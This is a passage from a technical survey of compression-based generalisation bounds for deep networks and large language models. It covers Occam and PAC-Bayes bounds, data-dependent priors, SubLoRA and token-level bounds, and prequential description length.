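| Conversion to a prefix code | 2 log₂ 452 + 1, rounded up | 19 |
| Total | | 471 |

The same weights at 32 bits each would take 640,000 bits. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the general Occam bound limits the gap between training error and expected error to 5.8 percentage points. If the compressed network misclassifies 10% of its training images, its expected error is at most 15.8%.

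Doubling d to 400, with the same frequencies, raises the total to 827 bits and the limit on the gap to 7.6 points. The larger subspace gives a better bound only if it lowers the training error by more than 1.8 points. The search over d is meant to find the best balance between description length and training error, much as MDL balanced the length of a spam rule against its exceptions.

For CIFAR-10, the best balance was d = 3,500 with seven levels. Each entry then needs at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, so by the formula the list takes at most 10,024 bits, which agrees with the reported size of 1.2 KB. The network was a small convolutional one with slightly more weights than training images.

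### The bounds beside test errors

The table gives the main results, which hold with 95% confidence. Lotfi and colleagues do not give test errors for their compressed networks, so the last column shows the errors of ordinary networks. The errors for MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets come from a comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The ImageNet figure is the validation error of Zhou and colleagues' pruned MobileNet. The training errors are approximate and were calculated from the sizes and bounds using Catoni's formula. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10.

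| Dataset | Compressed size | Implied training error | Bound on expected error | Error of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 4% | 11.6% | 1% (LeNet-5) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 32% | 58.2% | 4.7% (ResNet-18) |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 63% | 94.6% | 21.2% (ResNet-18) |
| ImageNet | 46 KB | 73% | 93.5% | 40% (pruned MobileNet) |

(For ImageNet, the paper's tables give 93.5% and its text gives 94.1%.)

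All four bounds are non-vacuous. The descriptions are about 94% shorter than those of Zhou and colleagues on MNIST and about 87% shorter on ImageNet. The bounds for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were the first non-vacuous ones for those datasets to use a prior chosen without training data.

The bounds are still high compared with the test errors. Much of the excess is the training error of the compressed network, which misclassifies about a third of its CIFAR-10 training images, whereas an ordinary network misclassifies almost none. A longer description would reduce the training error but increase the complexity term by more. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, likewise found that the quantised network's training error dominates the bound, while the KL term barely changes as the training set grows.

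The subspace accounts for most of the improvement over Zhou and colleagues. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning but kept the rest of their method, the MNIST description grew from 0.4 to 6.5 KB and the bound rose to 47.9%. On CIFAR-10, they could prune only 52% of the weights before accuracy dropped significantly. The resulting description took 57.8 KB, and the bound was 100%.

### Changing the data, the network and the training

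A loose bound can still be informative if it rises and falls with test error. Lotfi and colleagues changed the data, the network and the training method in ways known or thought to help or harm generalisation, and measured how their bounds changed.

With shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% at every subspace dimension. Small subspaces could not fit the labels, and in subspaces large enough to fit them, the description was longer than the labels. This was inevitable with random labels. The true labels take 20.3 KB to list directly, but the best model and the corrections to its predictions take only 8.6 KB together. This two-part code saves more than half the bits, so the true labels are very far from random.

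Convolutional networks apply the same local filters across an image, while fully connected networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Lotfi and colleagues compared one of each, both with about 500,000 weights. On normal CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network was more compressible and had a lower generalisation bound. Shuffling the pixels made it much less compressible and raised its bound above that of the fully connected network, which the shuffling did not affect. The number of weights did not change, so it can't explain the reversal.

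A rotationally equivariant network is built so that when its input rotates, its internal features rotate correspondingly. Lotfi and colleagues compared a network equivariant to eight rotations with an ordinary one, each with about 1.45 million weights. On 12,000 rotated MNIST digits, the equivariant network was more compressible and its error bound was lower. The advantage disappeared on upright digits, which lack this rotational symmetry, because building in a symmetry shortens the description only when the data share it.

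In the transfer learning experiments, θ₀ is a network already trained on another dataset instead of a random starting point. The prior is still valid because it doesn't depend on the new training images. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1% and the CIFAR-100 bound from 94.6% to 81.3%. Starting from one trained on photographs of house numbers lowered the MNIST bound from 11.6% to 9.0%. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from fitting the data better. The implied training error fell from about 32% to 14%, while the description shrank only from 1.2 to 1.0 KB. The description length doesn't include the pretrained network, so the bound covers only what the network learned from the new dataset.

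**Training without stochastic gradients.** Ordinary training computes each step from a small random batch of images, and many researchers have suggested that this randomness steers networks towards solutions that generalise. Full-batch training uses all the images at every step and so removes it. The bounds changed little:

| Dataset and network | Random batches | Full batch, best result |
|---|---|---|
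| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 11.6% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 58.2% | 61.4% |

Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the randomness may help but is not needed to explain why networks generalise. The last row, which appears only in their appendix, shows a difference of 3.2 points, well above the variation of about 0.5 points between repeated runs. So random batches may have some effect on compressibility, but most of the compressibility remains without them.

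**Model size.** Larger networks tend to generalise better in practice, but the bounds tend to get worse as networks grow. When Lotfi and colleagues widened their convolutional network, each weight took fewer bits on average, but the total description slowly grew and the bound got worse. The best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than training images. They suggest that a better compression method might reverse this trend. With d fixed at 35,000, the bound reproduced double descent, a pattern in which test error rises and then falls again as a network gets wider, but they expect the bound to worsen again at even larger widths.

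The bounds therefore track how generalisation changes with the structure of the data and with how well the architecture fits that structure, but not how it changes with network size, which was the original puzzle about large networks.

### Priors trained on part of the data

Using some of the training data to choose the prior can give much lower bounds. The method splits the training set in two and trains a network on the first part. The prior assigns short codewords to networks close to that one. The bound is then calculated from the training error on the second part, with n equal to the number of examples in that part. The bound is valid because the prior does not depend on the second part.

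Dziugaite and colleagues used such priors in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2021) and obtained a bound of 23% on CIFAR-10. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2021), reached 16.7%, whereas their method gave about 90% with a prior that used no data. Lotfi and colleagues found a similar drop with their own method:

| Dataset | Prior chosen without training data | Prior trained on part of the data |
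|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds fall because most of the learning happens before any bits are counted. A network trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images already classifies most new images correctly. The final network can stay very close to this first network, so it takes few bits to describe relative to the prior.

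In Lotfi and colleagues' experiments, the best subspace dimension with such a prior was zero on every dataset. The final network was therefore identical to the one at the centre of the prior, and the second part of the data was used only to measure its error. This is the same as testing a finished network on held-out images, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single model applies. For CIFAR-10 the held-out part had 10,000 images, and at 95% confidence the inequality adds only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error. The PAC-Bayes version adds a little more to account for the search over dimensions.

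Lotfi and colleagues argue from this that bounds with data-dependent priors do not explain generalisation. A validation set shows that a network does well on new images without showing why. The bound accounts only for what the network learned from the second part of the data, which here was nothing. It does not measure the description length of the network trained on the first part, which could be millions of bits. Lotfi and colleagues also applied Hoeffding's inequality directly to networks trained on part of the data, and got bounds at least as good as the published ones with data-dependent priors.

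The bounds are still valid, and 16.6% is a far more useful guarantee on a network's error than 58.2%. The criticism would not apply to a method that learned a great deal from the second part of the data while keeping its description short.

Later experiments suggest that this is hard to achieve. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on half of their CIFAR-10 training data, then fitted a small compressed adjustment using the rest. The adjustment took 0.03 KB, about 250 bits, and improved the network marginally, if at all, even after an extensive search over settings. The bound was 20.15% and the test error 14.95%. Another of their experiments used a distribution over weights and a prior trained on 60 or 70% of the data. On CIFAR-10, the KL divergence was 1.62 nats, or 2.3 bits, the bound was 14.04% and the test error was 11.33%.

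### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on bounds for the trained network itself, without compressing it or adding noise to its weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) obtains such bounds by dividing up the input space. Bazinet and colleagues computed a bound of this type for their own networks and got 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, about the error rate of random guessing.

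Their own method starts from a second network that already has a good bound on its error, such as a compressed one. The original network can be wrong only where the second network is wrong or where the two disagree. Its expected error is therefore at most the second network's expected error plus the rate of disagreement, which they estimate from unlabelled images. With the compressed ResNet-18 as the second network, the bound for the original was 35.06% on CIFAR-10, although its test error was only 5.84%. They got a lower bound, 17.36%, from a second network trained on a random subset of the images and tested on the rest.

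Göring and colleagues bound a network's error without measuring its weights. They classify each held-out image by a vote among the training images that produce the most similar outputs in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound adds this classifier's error rate, how often it disagrees with the network, and how much the network's predictions change when the network is trained on all the data instead of four fifths of it. Each part includes an allowance for sampling error. For a ResNet-50, the bound is 12.4% on CIFAR-10, where the test error is 4.3%, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, where the test error is 19.4%.

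The tightest of these results rely on held-out data, as the data-dependent priors do, rather than on shorter descriptions. In Göring and colleagues' October 2026 comparison, the only CIFAR bounds based on the description length of a network's weights are still the 58.2% and 94.6% from 2022.

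## Bounds for large language models

A language model takes the preceding text, its context, and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error is usually measured by log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits if the model gave probability p to the token that came next. This is also the length of the token in a code built from the model's predictions. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so uniform guessing has a loss of log₂ 50,257, or 15.62 bits per token. A bound on GPT-2's loss is vacuous if it is no lower than that.

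The Occam bound assumes independent examples and a bounded loss, and neither assumption holds for a language model's log loss on individual tokens. Each token in a document depends on the ones before it, and log loss has no upper limit because the model can assign the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Whole documents can be treated as independent examples, but there are too few of them. OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, has about 9 billion tokens but fewer than 9 million documents, while even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights.

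### Capping the loss

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. Where the original model gives a token probability p, the smoothed model gives it

(1 − α)p + α/V,

where V is the size of the vocabulary and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so no loss exceeds log₂(V/α). The distance between the largest and smallest possible losses is

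Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α) bits,

and the Occam bound's limit on the gap grows in proportion to Δ.

With α = 0.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary, the cap is 18.9 bits, Δ is 18.8 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. With α = 0.01, smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits, but the cap rises to 22.3 bits. Lotfi and colleagues chose the best of eight values of α after training, which adds 3 bits to the description. The guarantee covers the smoothed model.

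### Documents as examples

In the same paper, each document is one example, and its loss is the average over its tokens. If Δ is 19 bits, the bound keeps the gap below 1 bit per token only if the model's description is no longer than about one bit for every 125 documents. For OpenWebText, that is at most 72,000 bits, or less than 0.0006 bits for each weight of the smallest GPT-2.

To get near this figure, Lotfi and colleagues trained the model from scratch under two restrictions, a method they call SubLoRA. The first restriction is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which engineers normally use to fine-tune finished models. It keeps a weight matrix at its starting value and adds the product of two thin matrices. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while two thin matrices of rank 4 have 6,144 in total. The second restriction is the random subspace from the image experiments, which generates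 all the entries of the thin matrices from a shorter list of trainable numbers. Lotfi and colleagues tried lists of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers and quantised them to 11 or 17 levels.

These are the results for the smallest GPT-2, with losses in bits per token:

| Training method | Bound on expected loss | Loss on validation text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
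| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The SubLoRA bound was the first non-vacuous generalisation bound for a large language model. It is only 1.6 bits above the compressed model's validation loss, but the compressed model is far worse than the original. Its loss is 10.53 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, while the original's is 4.35 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 20. The compressed model often writes ungrammatical text.

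Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models get better bounds from the same data, but the evidence for this is weak. Four larger models, with 354 to 849 million parameters, had bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits, at most 0.17 below the smallest model's, and the bounds did not fall steadily with size. The bounds on how often the right token is missing from the model's top 100 guesses were slightly worse for every larger model. However, Lotfi and colleagues had searched much less thoroughly for good settings for the larger models.

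Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence gave a clearer result. This keeps word frequencies the same but destroys word order. The bounds got worse, and the bound on how often the model's first guess is wrong became vacuous. As with the shuffled pixels in the image experiments, compressibility depended on structure in the data.

### Tokens as examples

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, do not need to assume that the data points are independent. They treat the whole corpus as one sequence of m tokens. At each position, the preceding text determines the true distribution of the next token. Let Z be the model's expected loss under that distribution minus its loss on the token that actually came next. Z is zero on average, whatever the preceding text.

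A running total of such terms is a martingale. It behaves like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games but can choose each stake after seeing the earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits these totals just as Hoeffding's inequality limits sums of independent terms. For a single model fixed in advance, the average of Z exceeds t with probability at most e^(−2mt²/Δ²). Dividing the failure budget among models according to the prior then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model at once,

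average expected next-token loss ≤ training loss + Δ√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The formula has the same form as before, but m counts tokens instead of documents. With OpenWebText and a Δ of 19 bits, the model's description can be about 72 million bits long while the gap stays below 1 bit per token. That is 0.58 bits per weight for the smallest GPT-2. Lotfi and colleagues also trained a small extra output layer to choose α separately for each token, which lowered the bounds further.

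With so many more bits available, the random subspace made the bound worse overall. SubLoRA's token-level bound was 10.49 bits, compared with 7.85 for an improved version of LoRA without the subspace. Quantising OpenAI's published 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with no change to its training, gave a bound of 7.61 bits, and the quantised model still writes coherent sentences.

The method also gives non-vacuous bounds for Meta's Llama 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters. Lotfi and colleagues evaluated quantised versions on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bounds are in bits per token, and uniform guessing costs 14.97:

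| Model | 2 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 4.49 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 4.52 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 6.14 | 7.33 |

(The paper's summary table gives 6.39 for the largest model at 2 bits, but its full table has almost that figure for the version tuned for dialogue.)

The bound covers every model in a code fixed independently of the Amber sample, so it holds even though Lotfi and colleagues did not know what data Meta had used for training.

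The bounds get worse as models grow if the dataset stays fixed. The 70-billion-parameter model takes ten times as many bits as the 7-billion one, so its complexity term is about three times as large, and its lower training loss does not make up for this. The bounds for the published GPT-2 models also rise with size, from 7.61 bits at 124 million parameters to 8.50 at 355 million and 10.47 at 774 million.

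A bound of 7.6 bits might reflect nothing more than word frequencies and common pairs of words. To check, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last k tokens in the training data. They compared these with quantised GPT-2 models restricted to the same k tokens of context:

| Tokens of context | Bound for GPT-2 | Bound for the Markov chain |
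|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 1,024 | 7.6 | – |

The best Markov chain has a bound of 10.5 bits. Chains with longer contexts do worse because their tables of counts become too large, so GPT-2's bound must reflect more than short-range counts. But increasing the context from 4 tokens to 1,024 lowers GPT-2's bound by only 0.3 bits, so the comparison with Markov chains is little evidence of what GPT-2 learned from longer passages.

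### Using the variation of the loss

Azuma's inequality allows for the full range Δ at every token, although most losses vary much less than that. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* derives a bound that uses the measured variation instead. Let C be the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. For a model with N weights at b bits each, trained on D tokens,

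C = (N/D) × b × ln 2,

plus a negligible amount for δ. C is therefore the number of parameters per token times the number of nats per parameter.

The proof compares the loss on each token with a forecast made before that token appears. The forecast is the average loss the model would have if its own predicted probabilities were correct. Let v be the average squared difference between forecast and loss. For each token, the proof constructs a factor whose average is at most 1 given the earlier text. It multiplies these factors together and applies Markov's inequality to the product. For any positive number s fixed in advance, this leads to

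gap ≤ ΔC + sC + v/s.

The best s is √(v/C), which gives ΔC + 2√(vC). Because this s depends on the data, the final version is computed for 1,000 values of s, which adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the description length. The variation term becomes Σ√C, where Σ is at most about 2√v and in practice roughly five times smaller. The range Δ is now multiplied by C instead of √(C/2), so at C = 0.1 the factor is 0.1 instead of 0.22.

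Smoothing caps the loss at ln(V/α) nats, so ΔC becomes C ln V + C ln(1/α). Smoothing also raises the training loss by about α. When α is close to C, these two extra costs, C ln(1/α) and α, add up to at most √(2C). The last step accounts for quantisation, which usually raises the training loss. The complete bound is

expected loss of the smoothed, quantised copy ≤ training loss of the original + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap,

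where the quantisation gap is the copy's training loss before smoothing minus the original's.

The paper's example has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per parameter. That token-to-parameter ratio is close to optimal for a fixed computing budget under the Chinchilla scaling laws (Hoffmann et al., 2022). C is then 3 × 0.693/20, or 0.104, which the paper rounds to 1/9.

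| Term | Source of the cost | Calculation | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Description length times the loss of uniform guessing | 11 × 1/9 | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | Variation of the loss | 1/10 × 1/3 | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Smoothing | 1.4 × 1/3 | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | Rounding the weights | | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 1.82 |

(Without the rounding, the total is about 1.7.)

The training loss of such a model is about 2 nats, so the bound on its expected loss is about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. The bound is far from vacuous, but it allows a gap between training and expected loss almost as large as the training loss. In practice, this gap is extremely small when training uses each text only once or a few times.

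### Does the gap shrink with scale?

The same paper tests the bound on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data and intermediate checkpoints are public, so the paper could use the checkpoint of each model closest to 20 training tokens per parameter. The 12-billion-parameter model did not quantise properly, so the largest model with a result has 6.9 billion parameters. The values for the two smallest models are interpolated between checkpoints.

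With 4 bits per weight, the bound on the expected loss fell as the models grew, partly because the training loss fell. The quantisation gap and the variation term, which are both part of the limit on the gap, also shrank. The fitted curve for Σ is 0.27 + 8337 × N^(−0.54), which falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 6.9 billion. But C is the same at every size, because the bits per weight and the tokens per parameter are fixed. The two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), therefore add up to about 2.0 nats at every size, and the limit on the gap can't fall below that.

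The limit keeps falling only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter. The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect this, which is that rounding does less damage when the loss is sensitive to changes in only a few directions of weight space. Measurements on the Pythia models roughly fit that condition. However, the rounding method used in the argument needs too much computation to run in practice.

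The other evidence is an estimate of how much information each model absorbed, based on how its loss fell during training. By this estimate, description length grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, while the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the parameters, so C falls. At Pythia's sizes, the estimate gives worse bounds than counting 4 bits per weight, and the fitted curves for the two methods cross only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. If the Chinchilla law continues to hold, ten times as much data would eventually lower the limit on the gap by about a third.

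The theorem holds for any model with a valid code, and the small improvement at 4 bits was measured. The claim that the limit keeps shrinking is an extrapolation. It assumes the scaling law continues and relies on an estimate that does not correspond to an actual code for the model. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) later supplied a valid code of about one bit per parameter, and the bounds based on it tighten with scale.

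### New tokens after old contexts

The token-level theorems bound an expected loss averaged over the contexts in the training set, with only the next token drawn afresh. If a training document contains "Add two cups of flour", one term in the average is the expected loss on the word after "Add two cups of", which might be "sugar" or "milk" when redrawn. The theorems do not bound the loss on new documents, such as a different recipe, and would hold even for a model that predicted well after the training contexts and badly after all others.

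Memorising the training text is not enough to achieve a low token-level loss, because many contexts have several plausible continuations. Lotfi and colleagues used Llama 2 to approximate the true distribution of the next token after contexts from Amber, and found that it was usually spread over many tokens, especially at the start of a text. A model that had stored only the original continuations would do badly when a different token followed the same context.

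They also argue that token-level loss predicts performance on other tasks. Across four GPT-2 models, their estimate of this loss had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on standard language tests. This evidence is limited because the models come from one family and differ mainly in size, so almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly. The correlation is also with the estimated loss rather than the bound, which gets worse as GPT-2 models grow.

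In some applications, the old contexts are the relevant ones. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence of amino acids and look for promising substitutions. For a 94-million-parameter model trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for uniform guessing.

Document-level bounds cover new documents only if they come from the same source as the training documents. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) also bounds the average gap on new sequences. It assumes that the data come from a Markov process and that each prediction uses only a fixed number of preceding tokens. The bound grows roughly in proportion to that number, so it is much weaker for models that use thousands of tokens of context.

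*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) shortens the description by counting together all quantised versions of a model that have the same loss on every input. For one small four-layer model, this lowered the bound from 0.633 to 0.602 bits per token. The bound applies to a fixed, finite collection of contexts, not to new text in general.

Bounds for a particular task need independent examples of that task. In a 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to recognise pairs of questions with the same meaning. The bound on the error rate was 35.3% when they started from a pretrained model and 71.7% when they started from random weights. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The description length covers only the changes made in fine-tuning.

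*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau et al., 2026) reduces the description length further by letting the task data influence the model only through comparisons between candidate versions. Each comparison with two possible outcomes adds one bit, however many weights change. With 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the gap between training and expected error stays below 10 percentage points for up to 283 such comparisons. The starting model must be independent of the task examples, so the guarantee fails if the pretraining data included them.

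## Measuring description length from the training run

A list of quantised weights gets longer as a network gets larger, even if the network has learned very little. An alternative is to describe the training run. If the receiver can repeat the training, the sender only has to supply the data the receiver lacks, and the receiver can then compute the weights by training on it.

### Sending the labels block by block

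In a prequential (short for "predictive sequential") code, the sender and the receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. They agree beforehand on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, so that training on the same data gives them identical networks. Suppose there are 1,000 images in ten classes, and the sender divides the labels into three blocks.

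1. The sender transmits the first 100 labels without a network, at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits each. Both parties then train a network on these 100 labels.
2. The sender codes the next 300 labels using this network's predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, and the average here is 1.5 bits. Both parties then train a network on all 400 labels.
3. This network is more accurate, so the last 600 labels cost only 0.8 bits each on average.

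The total is 332 + 450 + 480 = 1,262 bits, compared with 3,322 bits for listing the labels. The receiver now has every label and can train the same final network as the sender, although the sender never transmitted any weights.

Each block of labels is a rectangle on a graph of the loss on each new label against the number of labels already sent. The rectangle's width is the number of labels in the block and its height is their average loss, so the total code length is the area under the curve. A network that learns quickly has a shorter code because its loss drops early.

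The training procedure adds no bits if the two parties fix it in advance. But the total is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data only if it also includes the length of the learning algorithm, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) explains. Retraining after every label would take too much computation, so the sender encodes labels in blocks. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes the blocks exponentially longer as training proceeds, because loss tends to fall with the logarithm of the amount of data.

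Each block acts as a test set for the network trained on the earlier blocks, so a short prequential code means that the network predicted new labels well throughout training. The code's length measures generalisation in bits and is not a separate explanation for it.

### The labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several codes for sending the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10. One kbit is 1,000 bits:

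| Code | MNIST: kbits | MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: kbits | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
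| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

(The two-part figures count only the weights, so the full codes would be longer. For the variational code, another of the paper's tables gives 22.2 kbits and 98.2% on MNIST, and 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.)

The prequential code sends the CIFAR-10 labels, along with a network that is 93.3% accurate, in 27% of the bits needed to list the labels directly. A network with many weights can therefore have a short description. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues built a two-part code that needed 8.6 KB, or about 70 kbits, for the same labels.

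Much of the prequential length comes from the start of training, when a large network has few examples and overfits them. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted better than uniform guessing after about 1,000 labels, but its total code length did not fall below that of uniform guessing until about 5,000. By then the sender had used 16.6 kbits, over a third of the final total, on a tenth of the labels. Blier and Ollivier reduced this length by switching, which means coding each block of labels with whichever of several models does best on it. The sender also has to transmit the choice of model, but this takes very few bits. On CIFAR-10, switching shortened the code by 10.7 kbits. Switching between copies of one network trained for different lengths of time worked almost as well.

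### Why the variational codes were long

A variational code gives each weight a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and the sender transmits a random draw from these distributions. With the bits-back saving, the description length is the KL divergence from the prior plus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels. A wider spread means a weight takes fewer bits to send, but it makes the predictions noisier. Training minimises the description length directly, but the resulting code was still about twice as long as the prequential code on CIFAR-10 and six times as long on MNIST.

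Blier and Ollivier suggest three possible reasons but leave the question open. The optimiser may not have found the best distributions. Independent normal distributions may also be a poor match for the exact Bayesian posterior, which can contain complicated dependencies between weights. This mismatch adds the KL divergence between the two distributions to the code length. Finally, even a code based on the exact posterior might be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the prior was the cause, because normal priors with several different spreads gave similar results.

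Classical theory does not predict such differences. Under certain strong conditions, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes for a model with d parameters and n training examples all need about (d/2) log₂ n bits beyond those required by the unavoidable randomness in the labels. For a million weights and 50,000 images, the formula gives 7.8 million extra bits, more than 170 times the length of the whole prequential code for CIFAR-10. Deep networks do not usually meet the conditions, so the formula does not apply to them.

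The variational code did distinguish true labels from random ones. Blier and Ollivier trained a small network on MNIST with random labels. Ordinary training could memorise these labels, but variational training ended with uniform predictions and no information in the weights. With the true labels, the weights accounted for half of the description length.

### Subtracting the cost of the data

A prequential code describes the labels and the network together. To estimate the network's share, many researchers subtract the number of bits needed to code the same labels with the final network. In the three-block example, suppose the final network's training loss is 0.1 bits per label. Coding all 1,000 labels with it would take 100 bits, which leaves 1,162 bits for the network. Statisticians call this difference the regret. On the graph, it is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line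 at the final training loss.

Regret can distinguish a network that has memorised random labels from one that has learned true ones, which parameter counts and measures of capacity could not do. A network that memorises 50,000 random labels has a regret of about 166,000 bits or more, because the labels cannot be compressed and the final network codes them in almost no bits. Blier and Ollivier's network, trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, has a regret of at most 45,300 bits, the length of the whole code.

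However, the regret is not the length of a valid code for the network, as Qiu and colleagues point out. In the example, no message of 1,162 bits lets the receiver rebuild the network, because the receiver has to train on the labels, and receiving them takes all 1,262 bits. The regret can also be negative if the final network fits the data badly, and a single negative length would violate Kraft's inequality. The regret therefore cannot replace L in the Occam bound. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* based its extrapolation on a regret estimate of this kind.

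### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on new data instead of its training loss:

excess description length = prequential length − n × test loss.

If the network in the example has a test loss of 0.6 bits per label, its excess description length is 1,262 − 600 = 662 bits. This measure is meant to count only information that helps with new examples.

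Their main theorem is that this quantity is non-negative on average if no training step, on average, raises the expected loss on new data. Each label is new to the network that encodes it, so its expected code length is that network's expected loss. Under the assumption, the final network's expected loss is no higher than that of any earlier network. Training for too long can break the assumption and make the quantity negative.

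Donoway and colleagues show that the excess for random labels is zero on average if the predictions stay close to uniform. But a network that has memorised random labels may be confident and wrong on new images, which would raise its test loss above that of uniform guessing and make the excess negative.

They also consider how much one label can teach. Suppose a learner starts with 1,024 equally likely rules and only one of them predicts the label that arrives. That label identifies the correct rule and costs 10 bits, even if there are only two possible labels. Such surprises are rare, and the average cost of a two-way label is at most one bit. (The paper states one bit as the maximum for any single example, but for this learner it is the maximum only on average.)

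Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to study fine-tuning, which may bring out an ability that a language model already has or teach it a new one. They report that, in experiments with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the excess per token fell steadily with more data when the model already had the ability, and rose at first when it did not. Methods that train only a few added weights began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for existing abilities, and above 1 bit per trainable weight for new ones.

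Their generalisation theorem splits the improvement in expected loss from the initial network to the final one into two parts, one of which is the excess per example. It does not limit the difference between training loss and test loss. But the two subtractions together give a simple identity:

regret per example = (test loss − training loss) + excess description length per example.

In the three-block example, 1.162 = 0.5 + 0.662. When the excess is non-negative, the regret per example is therefore at least as large as the generalisation gap in log loss.

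### Does regret track the generalisation gap?

Yang and colleagues measured the regret of 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 networks covered three depths, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They trained each combination with four random seeds on each of five subsets of 15,000 images. The CIFAR-100 networks had 18 to 152 layers and used all 50,000 training images. In each run, they divided the training images into up to 40 blocks of growing size and continued training from the previous network at each step.

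Among CIFAR-10 networks with a training accuracy above 85%, regret per example had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, in both log loss and error rate. The best competing measure, based on estimates of how much information a network's weights and internal signals retain, had correlations of 0.84 for log loss and 0.72 for error rate. With rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences, regret's advantage on the log-loss gap was much smaller (0.88 against 0.85).

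The correlations on CIFAR-100 were also above 0.9. Three of these networks had negative regret. All three were small, had very strong weight decay, and reached a training accuracy below 25%.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights under a particular prior. That prior is the distribution of networks that the training procedure would produce on the same images if the labels were redrawn. The proof needs a condition that can fail when a network underfits or memorises its labels, and nobody can check it directly for a deep network.

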